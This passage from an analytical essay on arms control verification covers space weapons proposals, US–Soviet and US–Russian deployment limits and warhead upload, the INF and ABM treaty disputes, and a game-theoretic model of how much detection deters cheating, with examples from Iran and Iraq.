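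The United States objected to the 2008 draft and to a revised version in 2014. It pointed out that both would let states develop, test and stockpile missiles that attack satellites from the ground. China had destroyed one of its own satellites with such a missile in 2007. The draft would also let a state build orbital weapons and store them on Earth, ready for launch. It contained no verification measures, though it allowed for adding them later.

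The sponsors replied that the ban on using force would cover an attack on a satellite from anywhere, including the ground. They said that banning the missiles themselves would be difficult because interceptors built for missile defence can also hit satellites. They also thought inspecting spacecraft would be too difficult and expensive for now, and preferred to agree on the rule first and negotiate a verification protocol later. The Outer Space Treaty had no inspections in orbit either.

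The American objection about ground-based missiles is sound, because the draft only bans their use, like the Geneva Protocol, and a state could keep as many as it wanted. But the United States also had its own reasons to dislike the draft, which would ban interceptors in orbit. Neither side seems likely to accept a ban on the weapons it most wants to keep.

The comparison with the Outer Space Treaty is weaker than it looks when it comes to verification. A nuclear warhead is a distinctive object, even if nobody can see it inside a satellite, but almost any satellite that can manoeuvre could ram another. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) points out that a net for clearing debris closely resembles a weapon for capturing satellites. An inspector allowed to open such a satellite might still not know what it was for.

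In May 2024, after vetoing the American and Japanese text, Russia proposed a Security Council resolution against weapons of any kind in space. It failed with seven votes in favour, seven against and one abstention. The United States told the Council that Russia had just launched another satellite, Cosmos 2576, which was probably a weapon and was in the same orbit as an American government satellite. If that was true, the launch would not have broken the Outer Space Treaty, because nobody claimed that this weapon was nuclear. It would, however, have broken Russia's voluntary pledge not to be the first to place weapons in space, which Russia has urged other states to make since 2004.

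### Pledges not to test

In November 2021 Russia fired a missile at one of its defunct satellites. CEPA, a Washington research institute, notes that the debris endangered the crew of the International Space Station, including Russian cosmonauts. The following April the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of ground-launched anti-satellite missiles. More than thirty other states have since made similar promises. In December 2022 the General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to call on all states to do the same. Russia and China voted against the resolution, and India, which had conducted a destructive test in 2019, abstained.

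These pledges concern missiles fired from the ground, which the Russian and Chinese draft leaves out. They do not restrict weapons in orbit, which account for most of what the draft covers. They also do not require governments to decide which satellites are weapons. A government could hardly break its pledge in secret, because a destructive test produces hundreds or thousands of fragments that radars in several countries can track.

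A government that pledges not to destroy satellites in missile tests may still own the missiles, and may test them by aiming at an empty point in space. The United States gave up little by making this pledge, because it had already destroyed a satellite in 2008 with a modified missile-defence interceptor and still has interceptors of that type. Russia and China complain that the pledge protects countries that have already finished testing. The complaint has some merit, but it also applies to both of them, since each has destroyed a satellite of its own. The pledges mainly help prevent debris and would do little to prevent a war in space.

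### Did anyone want weapons there?

A common explanation for why these treaties have lasted is that they banned things nobody wanted, and a good deal of evidence supports it. McNamara thought that putting a bomb in orbit made it less accurate, easier to destroy and of little military value. Unlike a silo on the seabed, a missile submarine can move and hide, and Antarctica is far from most targets. Scharre and Lamberth find that most successful bans cover weapons that are not particularly effective, though they think it is too simple to conclude that states never give up useful ones.

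Some governments did want military options in these places. In 1952 Argentine forces fired a machine gun over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay in Antarctica, where the two countries had rival territorial claims. The Antarctic Treaty left those claims unresolved but provided that nothing done while it was in force would strengthen or weaken them, which removed one reason for sending troops. In 1963 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff sought a loophole for nuclear-armed missile defences in orbit but did not get it. The Soviet Union built an orbital bombardment system but never put a warhead into orbit.

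The drafters seem to have banned what states could do without and exempted most of what they wanted. The United States kept its seabed sensors, both superpowers kept their submarines and long-range missiles, and the Soviet Union kept its orbital missile under a generous reading of the text. This made the Outer Space and Seabed treaties easy to obey, so we can learn little from decades of compliance about how well they would hold if a major power badly wanted a forbidden weapon.

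Russia's suspected programme to put a nuclear weapon in orbit may test whether the ban can restrain a state that wants to break it. If Russia deploys the weapon, that will support the view that the ban lasted only while nobody wanted to break it. Continued restraint would be harder to interpret, because Russia has other reasons not to deploy or use such a weapon. An explosion would destroy Russian satellites as well as American ones, and would endanger the satellites and space station of China, whose support Russia needs.

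## Limits on deployed weapons: the US–Soviet and US–Russian treaties

From 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit how many long-range nuclear weapons they kept ready to fire, but they never agreed to give them up. Russia later agreed to such limits too. Most of these agreements were deployment limits, which capped missiles and bombers in service but not warheads in storage.

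Negotiators chose what to count largely based on what satellites could see. Satellites could count missile silos, which take many months to build and cannot move, and missile submarines, which have a row of large hatches and have to return to port. They could not count warheads, which are small enough to store by the hundreds in a bunker. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964, and similar talks succeeded in 1972, because satellite surveillance had improved in between.

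### What each treaty counted

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced their first agreements, known as SALT I, in May 1972. One of them froze the number of silos for intercontinental missiles at what each country had built or begun, roughly 1,050 for the United States and 1,600 for the Soviet Union. It also capped the number of submarine launch tubes. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide its launchers from them.

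Under SALT I a silo counted as one launcher, however many warheads its missile carried. Both countries were learning to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. The number of American strategic warheads grew by several thousand during the 1970s, while the number of launchers barely changed.

SALT II, signed in 1979 but never ratified, would have limited each side to 2,250 launchers, including bombers. The Congressional Research Service (1982) stressed that its limits applied to launchers, not missiles, so they did not cap the spare missiles a country could keep.

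The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) of 1991 limited warheads indirectly. It assigned an agreed number of warheads to each type of missile, and each side multiplied that number by how many missiles of that type it had deployed.

The Moscow Treaty of 2002 had the loosest rules. President George W. Bush had intended to cut American forces without a treaty and, according to the Congressional Research Service, signed one only because Russia insisted. The treaty required each country to have no more than 1,700 to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads by the end of 2012, when it was due to expire. It did not limit launchers, provide for inspections or set rules for counting warheads. The United States counted weapons stored at its bomber bases, but Russia did not, so their totals were not comparable.

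New START, signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also capped launchers and bombers, deployed or not, at 800. Without this second cap, a country could have kept hundreds of empty silos and filled them quickly.

| Agreement | Main limits | How a deployed missile counts | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972) | Existing silos; submarine tubes | As one launcher | Warheads, bombers, spare missiles |
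| START I (1991) | 6,000 warheads; 1,600 launchers and bombers | As the number of warheads agreed for its type | Stored warheads |
| Moscow Treaty (2002) | 1,700–2,200 warheads | No rule | Launchers, stored warheads |
| New START (2010) | 1,550 warheads; 700 deployed and 800 total launchers and bombers | As the number of warheads actually on it | Stored warheads |

The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains how inspectors checked the warhead count. Each side gave the other a list of how many warheads each missile carried. Inspectors then picked one missile at short notice and counted the objects on its nose. The host could cover the objects to hide their design, as long as inspectors could still count them. The treaty allowed 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons.

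Bombers were an exception because their weapons are normally kept in storage, so an inspector would have found none on board to count. New START therefore counted each bomber as one warhead, although some can carry 16 to 20. In *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits?*, Knox (2026) estimates that the United States keeps about 300 nuclear weapons at its bomber bases and another 480 for the same aircraft at a depot in New Mexico. The United States could have moved all 480 to the bases without raising its treaty total.

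### Upload: a worked example

Uploading means adding warheads from storage to a missile that has room for them. Suppose an imaginary country has 300 missiles in silos. Each carries one warhead but can hold three, and the country has 500 suitable warheads in storage. A treaty limits it to 350 deployed warheads.

| Invented example | Before upload | After upload |
|---|---|---|
| Silos visible from space | 300 | 300 |
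| Missiles carrying one warhead | 300 | 50 |
| Missiles carrying three warheads | 0 | 250 |
| **Deployed warheads** | **300** | **800** |
| Warheads in storage | 500 | 0 |

The missiles have room for 600 more warheads, but the country has only 500 in reserve. Loading them all raises its deployed total from 300 × 1 = 300 to (250 × 3) + (50 × 1) = 800. The country goes from 50 warheads below the limit to 450 above it without building a missile, a silo or a warhead. This would not have violated a treaty like SALT I, which counted only launchers. A limit of 350 on all the warheads it possessed would have required it to dismantle 450 of them beforehand.

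### How much the two countries could upload

Knox's estimates for the real arsenals, published in January 2026, draw on figures from the Federation of American Scientists.

| Force | Deployed warheads | Maximum after upload | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bombers | 300 | 780 | Weeks |
| US submarines | 970 | 1,920 | Six months |
| US land-based missiles | 400 | 800 | Several years |
| **US total** | **1,670** | **3,500** | |
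| Russian bombers | 200 | 586 | Weeks |
| Russian submarines | 640 | 992 | Months |
| Russian land-based missiles | 878 | 1,254 | Years |
| **Russian total** | **1,718** | **2,832** | |

*United States nuclear weapons, 2026*, by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, gives the commonly quoted total of about 1,770 deployed American warheads. That total also includes roughly 100 shorter-range bombs in Europe.

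The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* says that both arsenals could nearly double. Knox's numbers support this for the United States, but imply an increase of about 65 per cent for Russia. The newer *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Russia has 1,796 deployed strategic warheads and about 810 in storage, enough for an increase of 45 per cent, though it still quotes an older figure of up to 60 per cent. Some analysts think Russia could add thousands of warheads because it is secretive and can make new ones quickly, but that would depend on production as well as existing stocks.

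Neither country is likely to reach its maximum. A submarine whose missiles all carry eight warheads cannot fire fewer than eight at a time, so commanders would probably want to keep some missiles lightly loaded. For that reason, the Federation of American Scientists expects that the United States would realistically add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarine missiles, rather than the 800 to 900 that would fit. Some of the 400 American land-based missiles would need new hardware to hold and release several warheads, according to The War Zone.

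### Since New START expired

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had stopped inspections and data exchanges three years earlier but said it would keep to the numerical limits. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to observe them for another year if the United States did too. Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*, says Washington never formally answered, but Kristensen and colleagues cite a State Department official who rejected the offer and called the treaty a "bad deal".

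Russia then said it would stay within the limits as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*. The United States has made no such promise. Thomas DiNanno of the State Department said in February that the country had "non-deployed nuclear capacity" it could use if the president ordered it (Arms Control Association, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). In March the United States tested a land-based missile with two warheads (Nuclear Watch New Mexico, *Nuclear Weapons Issues & The Accelerating Arms Race*, 2026). The test is weak evidence of a plan to put more warheads on its missiles, because the country ran similar tests while the treaty was in force.

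On 19 November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) points out that no negotiations on limits are under way.

Lewis proposes that the United States, Russia and China each pledge to have no more than 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. None would need to cut anything, since the last figures the United States and Russia exchanged, for September 2022, were 659 and 540, and Lewis puts China at about 492. The countries could check compliance by satellite, without admitting inspectors. The proposal is close to the 1972 agreement and has the same weakness, since all three could still add warheads. China also has about 150 launchers that may be empty, and satellite images of a silo may not show whether there is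 a missile inside.

### A limit of zero: the intermediate-range treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether those missiles carried nuclear or conventional warheads. It also banned producing and flight-testing such missiles. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. They could remove the nuclear warheads beforehand and keep them.

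Richard Perle, an American defence official, came up with the idea of zero intermediate-range missiles and persuaded President Reagan to propose it in 1981. Perkovich suggests in *No Losers* that one motive was to appear interested in arms control so that Congress would pay for new weapons. The Soviet Union unexpectedly agreed six years later.

Satellites alone could not verify compliance with this treaty, because the missiles travelled on vehicles that could move at night. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its secret plants. Under the compromise that Coe and Vaynman describe, American inspectors watched the gates of one Soviet missile factory, where they could use a sensor to check whether a departing missile was of a banned type without learning the details of the lawful missiles made there.

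A breach is easier to prove when the limit is zero. If an inspector finds one complete missile of a banned type, the owner has broken the treaty, however many others exist. Under a limit of 700 deployed missiles, the inspector would have to show that the country had at least 701 deployed at the same time, without missing any or counting any twice.

In its last declaration under New START, in September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. Inspections had stopped, and the State Department later reported that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" during parts of 2024. It could not say whether Russia had complied. Even a few extra warheads would have breached the treaty, though they would have made almost no military difference.

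Bans on production and flight tests strengthen a ban on a whole type of missile. If a country may keep some missiles of that type, its factories, test launches and trained crews are all lawful, and it can hide extra missiles among the permitted ones. If it may keep none, any of these activities is suspicious. A country that hides a few old missiles but cannot test them will also become less sure that they work.

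The advantage of a zero limit is smaller when a numerical treaty requires detailed declarations. Under New START, every missile had a unique identifier, and countries had to keep undeployed missiles at named sites. A single unmarked missile in a forest, or a missile with more warheads than its owner had declared, would therefore have been evidence of a breach. A zero limit also doesn't help inspectors find a well-hidden missile, and they still have to show that what they find is of the banned type.

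### The 9M729

The INF Treaty broke down over the range of one Russian missile. In 2014 the Obama administration accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a range the treaty prohibited, which Russia denied. The Trump administration publicly identified the missile as the 9M729 in late 2017. Inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001, so the United States relied on its own intelligence.

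The INF Treaty let countries test missiles meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land, at any range. American intelligence officials said in 2018 that Russia had fired the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and then fired it a shorter distance from a mobile one. Each test could look lawful on its own, but together they showed that Russia had a mobile, ground-launched missile able to fly a forbidden distance.

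Russia acknowledged that the missile existed but gave its maximum range as 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it displayed a launcher and a missile container near Moscow. American officials stayed away and said that nobody could judge a missile's range by looking at it on the ground. The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019.

Kristensen and colleagues report that photographs of debris confirmed early in 2026 that Russia had fired 9M729s at Ukraine. The debris does not show how far the missiles flew, but Ukrainian officials had said in 2025 that one travelled more than 1,200 kilometres. If that is right, Russia's figure of 480 kilometres was false and the American accusation was probably correct. The flight broke no treaty, because the INF Treaty had ended six years earlier.

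### What "develop" meant in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The other main agreement of 1972, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited defences against long-range missiles. It allowed each country to deploy up to 100 interceptors at each of two sites, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site (Nuclear Threat Initiative). Article V went beyond limiting deployment and obliged each country "not to develop, test, or deploy" defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land vehicles (The Christian Science Monitor's *ABM Treaty excerpts*).

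The treaty did not define "develop". Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate in 1972 that the ban began when engineers took a prototype or rough working model out of the laboratory for field tests. This line was practical because satellites and other sensors could observe field tests but not work inside a laboratory. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Accords Are No Bar to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative* found a looser view in some of the testimony, which allowed development to continue up to deployment.

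The question became urgent after March 1983, when Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on missile defences that included lasers in space. On 6 October 1985 the national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty allowed the United States to develop and test such systems. This interpretation became known as the broad reading, and the older interpretation as the narrow reading.

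The two readings differed on which technologies Article V covered. The treaty defined a missile defence system as "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. Supporters of the broad reading took this to mean the technology of 1972. Under Agreed Statement D, attached to the treaty, the two sides would discuss limits on any systems "based on other physical principles" that appeared later. On the broad reading, that statement alone governed lasers, and it restricted only their deployment.

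Supporters of the narrow reading answered that "currently" only described what such systems looked like in 1972, and that the definition covered anything built to stop a missile. They thought Agreed Statement D dealt only with new technology at fixed sites on land, where the treaty already permitted development and testing. On this reading, Article V banned testing a laser weapon in space just as it banned testing an interceptor there.

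| Activity | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory research, including prototypes | Allowed | Allowed |
| Field test of a fixed, land-based laser weapon at an agreed range | Allowed | Allowed |
| Field test in space of an interceptor using 1972 technology | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Field test in space of a laser weapon | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Deployment of a laser weapon in space | Forbidden | Forbidden unless both sides agreed |

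The narrow reading seems stronger. Article V names space-based systems without any exception for new technology, and the broad reading would have let a country perfect a defence in orbit while it still counted as undeployed under the treaty. Smith complained that the broad reading would gut the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Reykjavik Summit*. After NATO allies objected, Secretary of State George Shultz promised in October 1985 that the United States would keep to the narrow reading in practice, but insisted that the broad one was legally justified.

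Even the narrow reading allowed considerable development and testing. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence*, which favoured the broad reading, acknowledged that the United States could still build prototypes, test them in laboratories and test new land-based components at fixed sites. Engineers could also test a device in the air or in space if it was not capable enough to count as a "component" of a defence. The Pentagon mounted a warhead-tracking sensor on an airliner and called it the Airborne Optical Adjunct, a name that presented it as an aid to a radar rather than a replacement.

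At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev asked for a stricter rule that would confine tests of space-based defences to laboratories for ten years. Reagan refused, and the two leaders left without agreeing on the large nuclear cuts they had discussed. Congress later refused to fund tests that went beyond the narrow reading of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the Clinton administration formally adopted that reading in 1993.

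The treaty's rules on radars caused fewer disputes over definitions. Each country could build new early-warning radars only on the edge of its territory, facing outwards. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. The Soviet Union claimed it was for tracking objects in space, but its location and the direction it faced were plain to see. The Soviet government admitted the breach in 1989 and later dismantled the radar.

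The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in June 2002. By then its officials wanted to develop and deploy missile defences against countries such as North Korea and Iran, and even the broad reading of the treaty would not have let them build a nationwide defence.

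## How the prohibited activity sets the difficulty of verification

American satellites spotted the Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk while it was under construction, but Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only from people who had worked in it. Much of the difference comes from what each treaty forbade, because a large radar has to stand in the open, while scientists can grow anthrax inside a vaccine institute.

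### The traces of each activity

Research leaves the fewest traces. A physicist who simulates a nuclear explosion on a computer produces nothing for a satellite to photograph. *Addressing Verification in the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (Mian, Patton and Glaser, 2017) cites a list of warning signs from the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, including neutron generators, the milling of plutonium or uranium into shells, and computer codes for simulating how materials behave under explosive shock. Analysts would look for several of these signs together, and for secrecy or military involvement that a civilian project would not need. The treaty that made Africa a nuclear-weapon-free zone forbids research on nuclear explosives, but it is hard to see how outsiders could check this with any confidence.

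Mian and colleagues think insiders are especially important for exposing such work, and they want a nuclear ban to require citizens to report it and to protect those who do. Insiders who speak out take considerable risks. Mordechai Vanunu, an Israeli technician, spent 18 years in prison for revealing details of Israel's nuclear weapons programme in 1986.

Production is usually easier to find because it needs plants, raw materials and time. The hardest part of making a nuclear weapon is producing the fissile material, roughly 4 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium or 15 kilograms of highly enriched uranium per bomb. But the centrifuges that enrich uranium can fit in a modest building. *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols* (Kemp, 2008) suggests looking instead for the plant that turns uranium into the gas that centrifuges need. Escaping gas reacts with moisture in the air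 to form particles that samplers downwind might catch. A later review, *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs*, found that nobody had yet deployed a robust system of this kind, partly because of cost and partly because simple countermeasures could defeat it.

Iran shows that a state can hide even a production plant. On 12 June 2025, the day before Israel began bombing its nuclear sites, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network there, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency had still not inspected the plant by November 2026. It did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held any nuclear material, according to The Jerusalem Post's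 *UN nuclear watchdog raises alarm over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant*.

Material in storage is harder to find than a working plant, because it needs no machinery and a state can move it. When the bombing began, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (UK government, 2025), a statement by Britain, France and Germany, put this at more than ten "significant quantities", each roughly enough for one bomb. In June 2026 the IAEA's director general told its board that the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge" of this material, meaning an unbroken record of where it was (IAEA, 2026). Inspectors who return will have to find the uranium and work out whether anyone has removed some of it.

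Proving that a state has no stock left is harder still. South Africa melted down the uranium cores of its six nuclear weapons and destroyed its design documents before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, but disclosed the programme only in 1993. Inspectors soon reported no sign of remaining weapons parts, but they had not watched the dismantling. The International Atomic Energy Agency did not conclude that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use until 2010, nineteen years after the country's first declaration. Mian and colleagues expect the same task to be much harder in Russia or the United States, which have made tens of thousands of warheads, unless inspectors can observe the dismantling. Analysts in 2014 could list about 100 sites worldwide thought to hold nuclear weapons, but inspectors cannot work out from a bunker's location how many warheads are inside.

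Some weapons become visible again when they are deployed, because a missile on alert needs a launcher, a crew and communications, though missiles on trucks can still be hidden.

Use is usually the most visible activity, since an attack leaves victims, debris and often video. But investigators arrive after the harm and may be unable to prove who was responsible, as happened after chemical attacks in Syria. Verifying a use ban therefore takes less peacetime monitoring than verifying a possession ban, but it gives much less warning.

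### How much detection is enough?

Monitoring does not have to catch every violation. It only has to make cheating a bad bet, and Coe and Vaynman model how good it must be for that. In their model, one state can secretly invest in a weapon and another watches for signs of it. Under a deal, the first state refrains and the second rewards it with concessions. If the second state detects cheating, the deal ends and the two fall back on an arms race or war. The model gives this condition for a deal that relies on the watching state's own intelligence:

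δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

The values below are invented. They assume that everything in dispute between the two states, added up over time, is worth 20.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Weight a state gives to the next period compared with this one | 0.95 |
| λ | Chance that one period of secret effort produces the weapon | 0.05 or 0.10 |
| τ | Chance of detection per period if the effort has not yet succeeded | Unknown |
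| k | Cost of one period of effort | 0.1 |
| S | Surplus, or what the two states together gain from keeping the deal | 2 |
| W | What the cheating state can expect once it has the weapon | 17 |
| V | What it can expect after punishment | 5 |

The right side of the condition is the temptation to cheat. The state gains W − V = 12 if its effort succeeds, which has probability λ, and it loses k either way. The left side is the expected punishment. The watching state can take away at most S, and it can do so if the effort succeeds and the new weapon becomes known, or if the effort fails but the watching state detects it. The probability of either is λ + τ(1 − λ). The gain and the punishment both arrive in the next period, so δ multiplies both.

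Solving for τ gives the lowest chance of detection that deters cheating:

τ ≥ {[δλ(W − V) − k] / (δS) − λ} / (1 − λ)

| Step | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Temptation, δλ(W − V) − k | 0.47 | 1.04 |
| Divided by δS = 1.9 | 0.247 | 0.547 |
| Minus λ | 0.197 | 0.447 |
| Divided by 1 − λ: **required τ** | **0.21** | **0.50** |

If the state becomes twice as likely to succeed in any one period, the watcher needs more than twice the chance of detecting it. If the chance of success per period (λ) is 0.05 and the chance of detection (τ) is 0.21, a state that kept cheating would get the weapon before anyone caught it about one time in five. The deal still holds because the state would be caught the other four times, which makes the attempt not worthwhile.

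Once λ passes about 0.175, the required τ is greater than 1, so even certain detection would not deter cheating, because the state would be too likely to finish arming before anyone could respond. Coe and Vaynman rule this case out by assuming that periods are short and that little arming can happen in each. That assumption is reasonable for a warship programme, but less so for a weapon that a state could assemble in days.

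The required τ also depends on the size of the gain, W − V. If W − V were 6 instead of 12, the required τ at λ = 0.10 would fall from 0.50 to 0.16. Coe and Vaynman therefore expect a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons to need less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden bombs matter much more when nobody else has any. A zero limit does, however, make a breach easier to prove, as with intermediate-range missiles.

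These calculations illustrate only one condition, that a state would not benefit from cheating in secret. They also leave out false alarms, which would make a deal harder to sustain because a state might face punishment even if it complied.

### What else inspectors might see

A state can raise τ by admitting inspectors. In the model, if inspection gave the other side no military advantage, the two states could always find a level of monitoring that made a deal work. But inspectors who confirm that a base contains no forbidden weapons also learn its layout, its defences and perhaps its weaknesses. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off, and it adds a second condition:

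1 + δA − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Here A is what the watching state could expect from attacking, or from an arms race, while the other state is open to inspection. The left side adds up what each state could get by openly breaking the deal. The watcher could exploit what it has learned, and the other could expel the inspectors and arm. The right side is the 20 that the two states have to divide. If the left side is more than 20, no division can satisfy both.

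In the invented example, suppose the watching state could expect a payoff of 13 from a conflict without inspections. Inspections may raise this to at most about 14.5 at λ = 0.05, and to about 13.9 at λ = 0.10. A state that can arm faster therefore needs closer monitoring but can safely accept less of it. A full solution would have to recompute both conditions together, because inspectors' findings also change the cheating state's expected payoff.

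The activity that a treaty forbids affects both conditions. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material with a ban on turning it into weapons. Reactors and enrichment plants are typically few, large, slow and hard to disguise. Building a weapon from existing material is a small, quick job that engineers could do at any of many military bases, and the explosive tests it requires can pass for conventional ones. Inspectors would have to visit far more sites to have the same chance of detecting this work, and those sites hold far more secrets.

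The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran followed this division. Inspectors monitored reactors and centrifuge plants closely but did not monitor the bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives. Critics saw this as a loophole, but Coe and Vaynman answer that inspections there could have given the United States targets for a later war, so Iran might have refused any deal that included them. The attacks of June 2025 made that fear easier to understand, although inspectors at the declared nuclear plants had provided the best evidence of what Iran was making. France, Germany, Britain and the United States maintain that no technical or safety reason now keeps inspectors out of the damaged plants (UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026)), but this does not address the worry that inspections would help someone plan another attack.

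Inspections may also expose a weakness. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its land and air forces partly because they would reveal how few military supplies it had, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised to help defend France against Germany, and officials feared that France would stop trusting the promise if it saw how low British stocks were. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited warships without inspections, because warships took years to build and spies could watch the shipyards.

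### Iraq, 1990–2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and sent inspectors to check. Iraq had come close to building a nuclear weapon before the war, and the United States had not realised how close. After the war, it hid most of its biological weapons programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Iraq had suspended all three programmes by 1996 but planned to resume them once sanctions ended.

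American intelligence agencies did not believe that Iraq's programmes had stopped. Coe and Vaynman note that the agencies based this conclusion almost entirely on presumption, because Iraq was so good at concealment that a lack of evidence seemed normal. Only very intrusive inspections could have reassured the agencies.

Such inspections would have threatened Saddam's survival. The United States was supporting plots against him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact plotters. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office, which had concealed the weapons programmes, also protected him. Almost all the inspections Iraq obstructed involved sites of this kind. In recordings captured after the invasion, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request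 would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq had weapons to hide.

Coe and Vaynman reject the common alternative explanation that Saddam wanted Iran to think he still had the weapons, citing the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, who found no evidence for it and a good deal against it. They also reject the argument that inspectors can never prove a negative, since an American-led survey established the truth after the invasion. That survey shows that inspectors with enough access would have succeeded, but it had the access of an occupying power, which no government would grant voluntarily.

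The further claim that the war would have been avoided without the trade-off is less convincing. UN inspectors returned in November 2002 and visited hundreds of sites, including palaces, without finding stockpiles, but the United States invaded in March 2003 anyway. By then its government may have wanted to remove Saddam whatever the inspectors reported, in which case better monitoring would not have prevented the war. The trade-off explains Iraq's obstruction in the 1990s better than it explains the American decision to invade.

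### Which technologies are hardest to monitor

Vaynman and Volpe ask why states have managed to limit some weapons technologies and not others. They examined 24 technologies in 29 episodes, counting a technology more than once if it changed enough, and rated each as high or low on distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, judging by a technology's physical form, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. Inspectors need to look more closely at a technology that is hard to distinguish, and a close look exposes more secrets if the technology is highly integrated.

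| Type of technology | Episodes | Examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, few uses | 2 | Long-range missiles after 1970; early satellites | Agreements with few information problems |
| Hard to distinguish, few uses | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology | Some agreements, with inspections or a narrow scope |
| Easy to distinguish, many uses | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery | Many agreements, relying on intelligence or restricted inspections |
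| Hard to distinguish, many uses | 5 | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology | Almost no agreements |

Nuclear inspections are intrusive, but states accept them partly because inspecting a power reactor reveals little about an army or an air force. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their nuclear plants, but they did not mention a risk to other military secrets. They also saw inspections as a useful way to show Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

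Limits on satellites went from being among the easiest to verify to being among the hardest. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also damage it. In talks on anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle banned. The Americans refused, but struggled to find a way to prove that it was not a weapon. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban would be impossible to verify, and that inspections could reveal information it was unwilling to share.

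The two studies disagree about why the missile talks failed in 1964 and succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe argue that military missiles and space rockets had become easier to tell apart. In 1962 American intelligence reported that the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as military missiles. By 1971 the military missiles were in silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres. Satellites improved over the same years, so we cannot tell from this case which change mattered more. Both probably contributed, since observers had to photograph the silos to notice the difference.

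The pattern across the 29 episodes is suggestive, but it depends on the researchers' judgement about where one technology ends and another begins, and how to weigh conflicting features. Chemical technology does not fit neatly, because its military uses are narrow but its industry is enormous. The most favourable group has only two episodes. Several other episodes, including hypersonic vehicles and early firearms, neither support nor contradict the theory, because states had other reasons not to want limits. The study also counts the Biological Weapons Convention as support, on the grounds that a treaty without verification is flawed. That is a fair description, but it makes the theory harder to refute. However, the researchers left out technologies that are only components or means of production, most of which would have seemed to confirm their theory, so they did not choose their cases simply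 to get a strong result.

### The cheapest activity to monitor

Neither study ranks activities for each technology, but together with the treaty record they suggest some rough pairings of technologies with the activities that are easiest to verify. Ease of verification here depends on both the money a state must spend and the secrets it must expose.

| Technology | Cheapest activity to monitor | Why | What this can miss |
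|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Production of fissile material | Few large plants, fairly isolated from other forces | Hidden plants; material made earlier |
| Chemical weapons | Large-scale production and storage | An arsenal needs hundreds of tonnes of agent and special filling lines | Small batches |
| Biological weapons | Use | Small laboratories can pass for medical ones | Everything before an attack |
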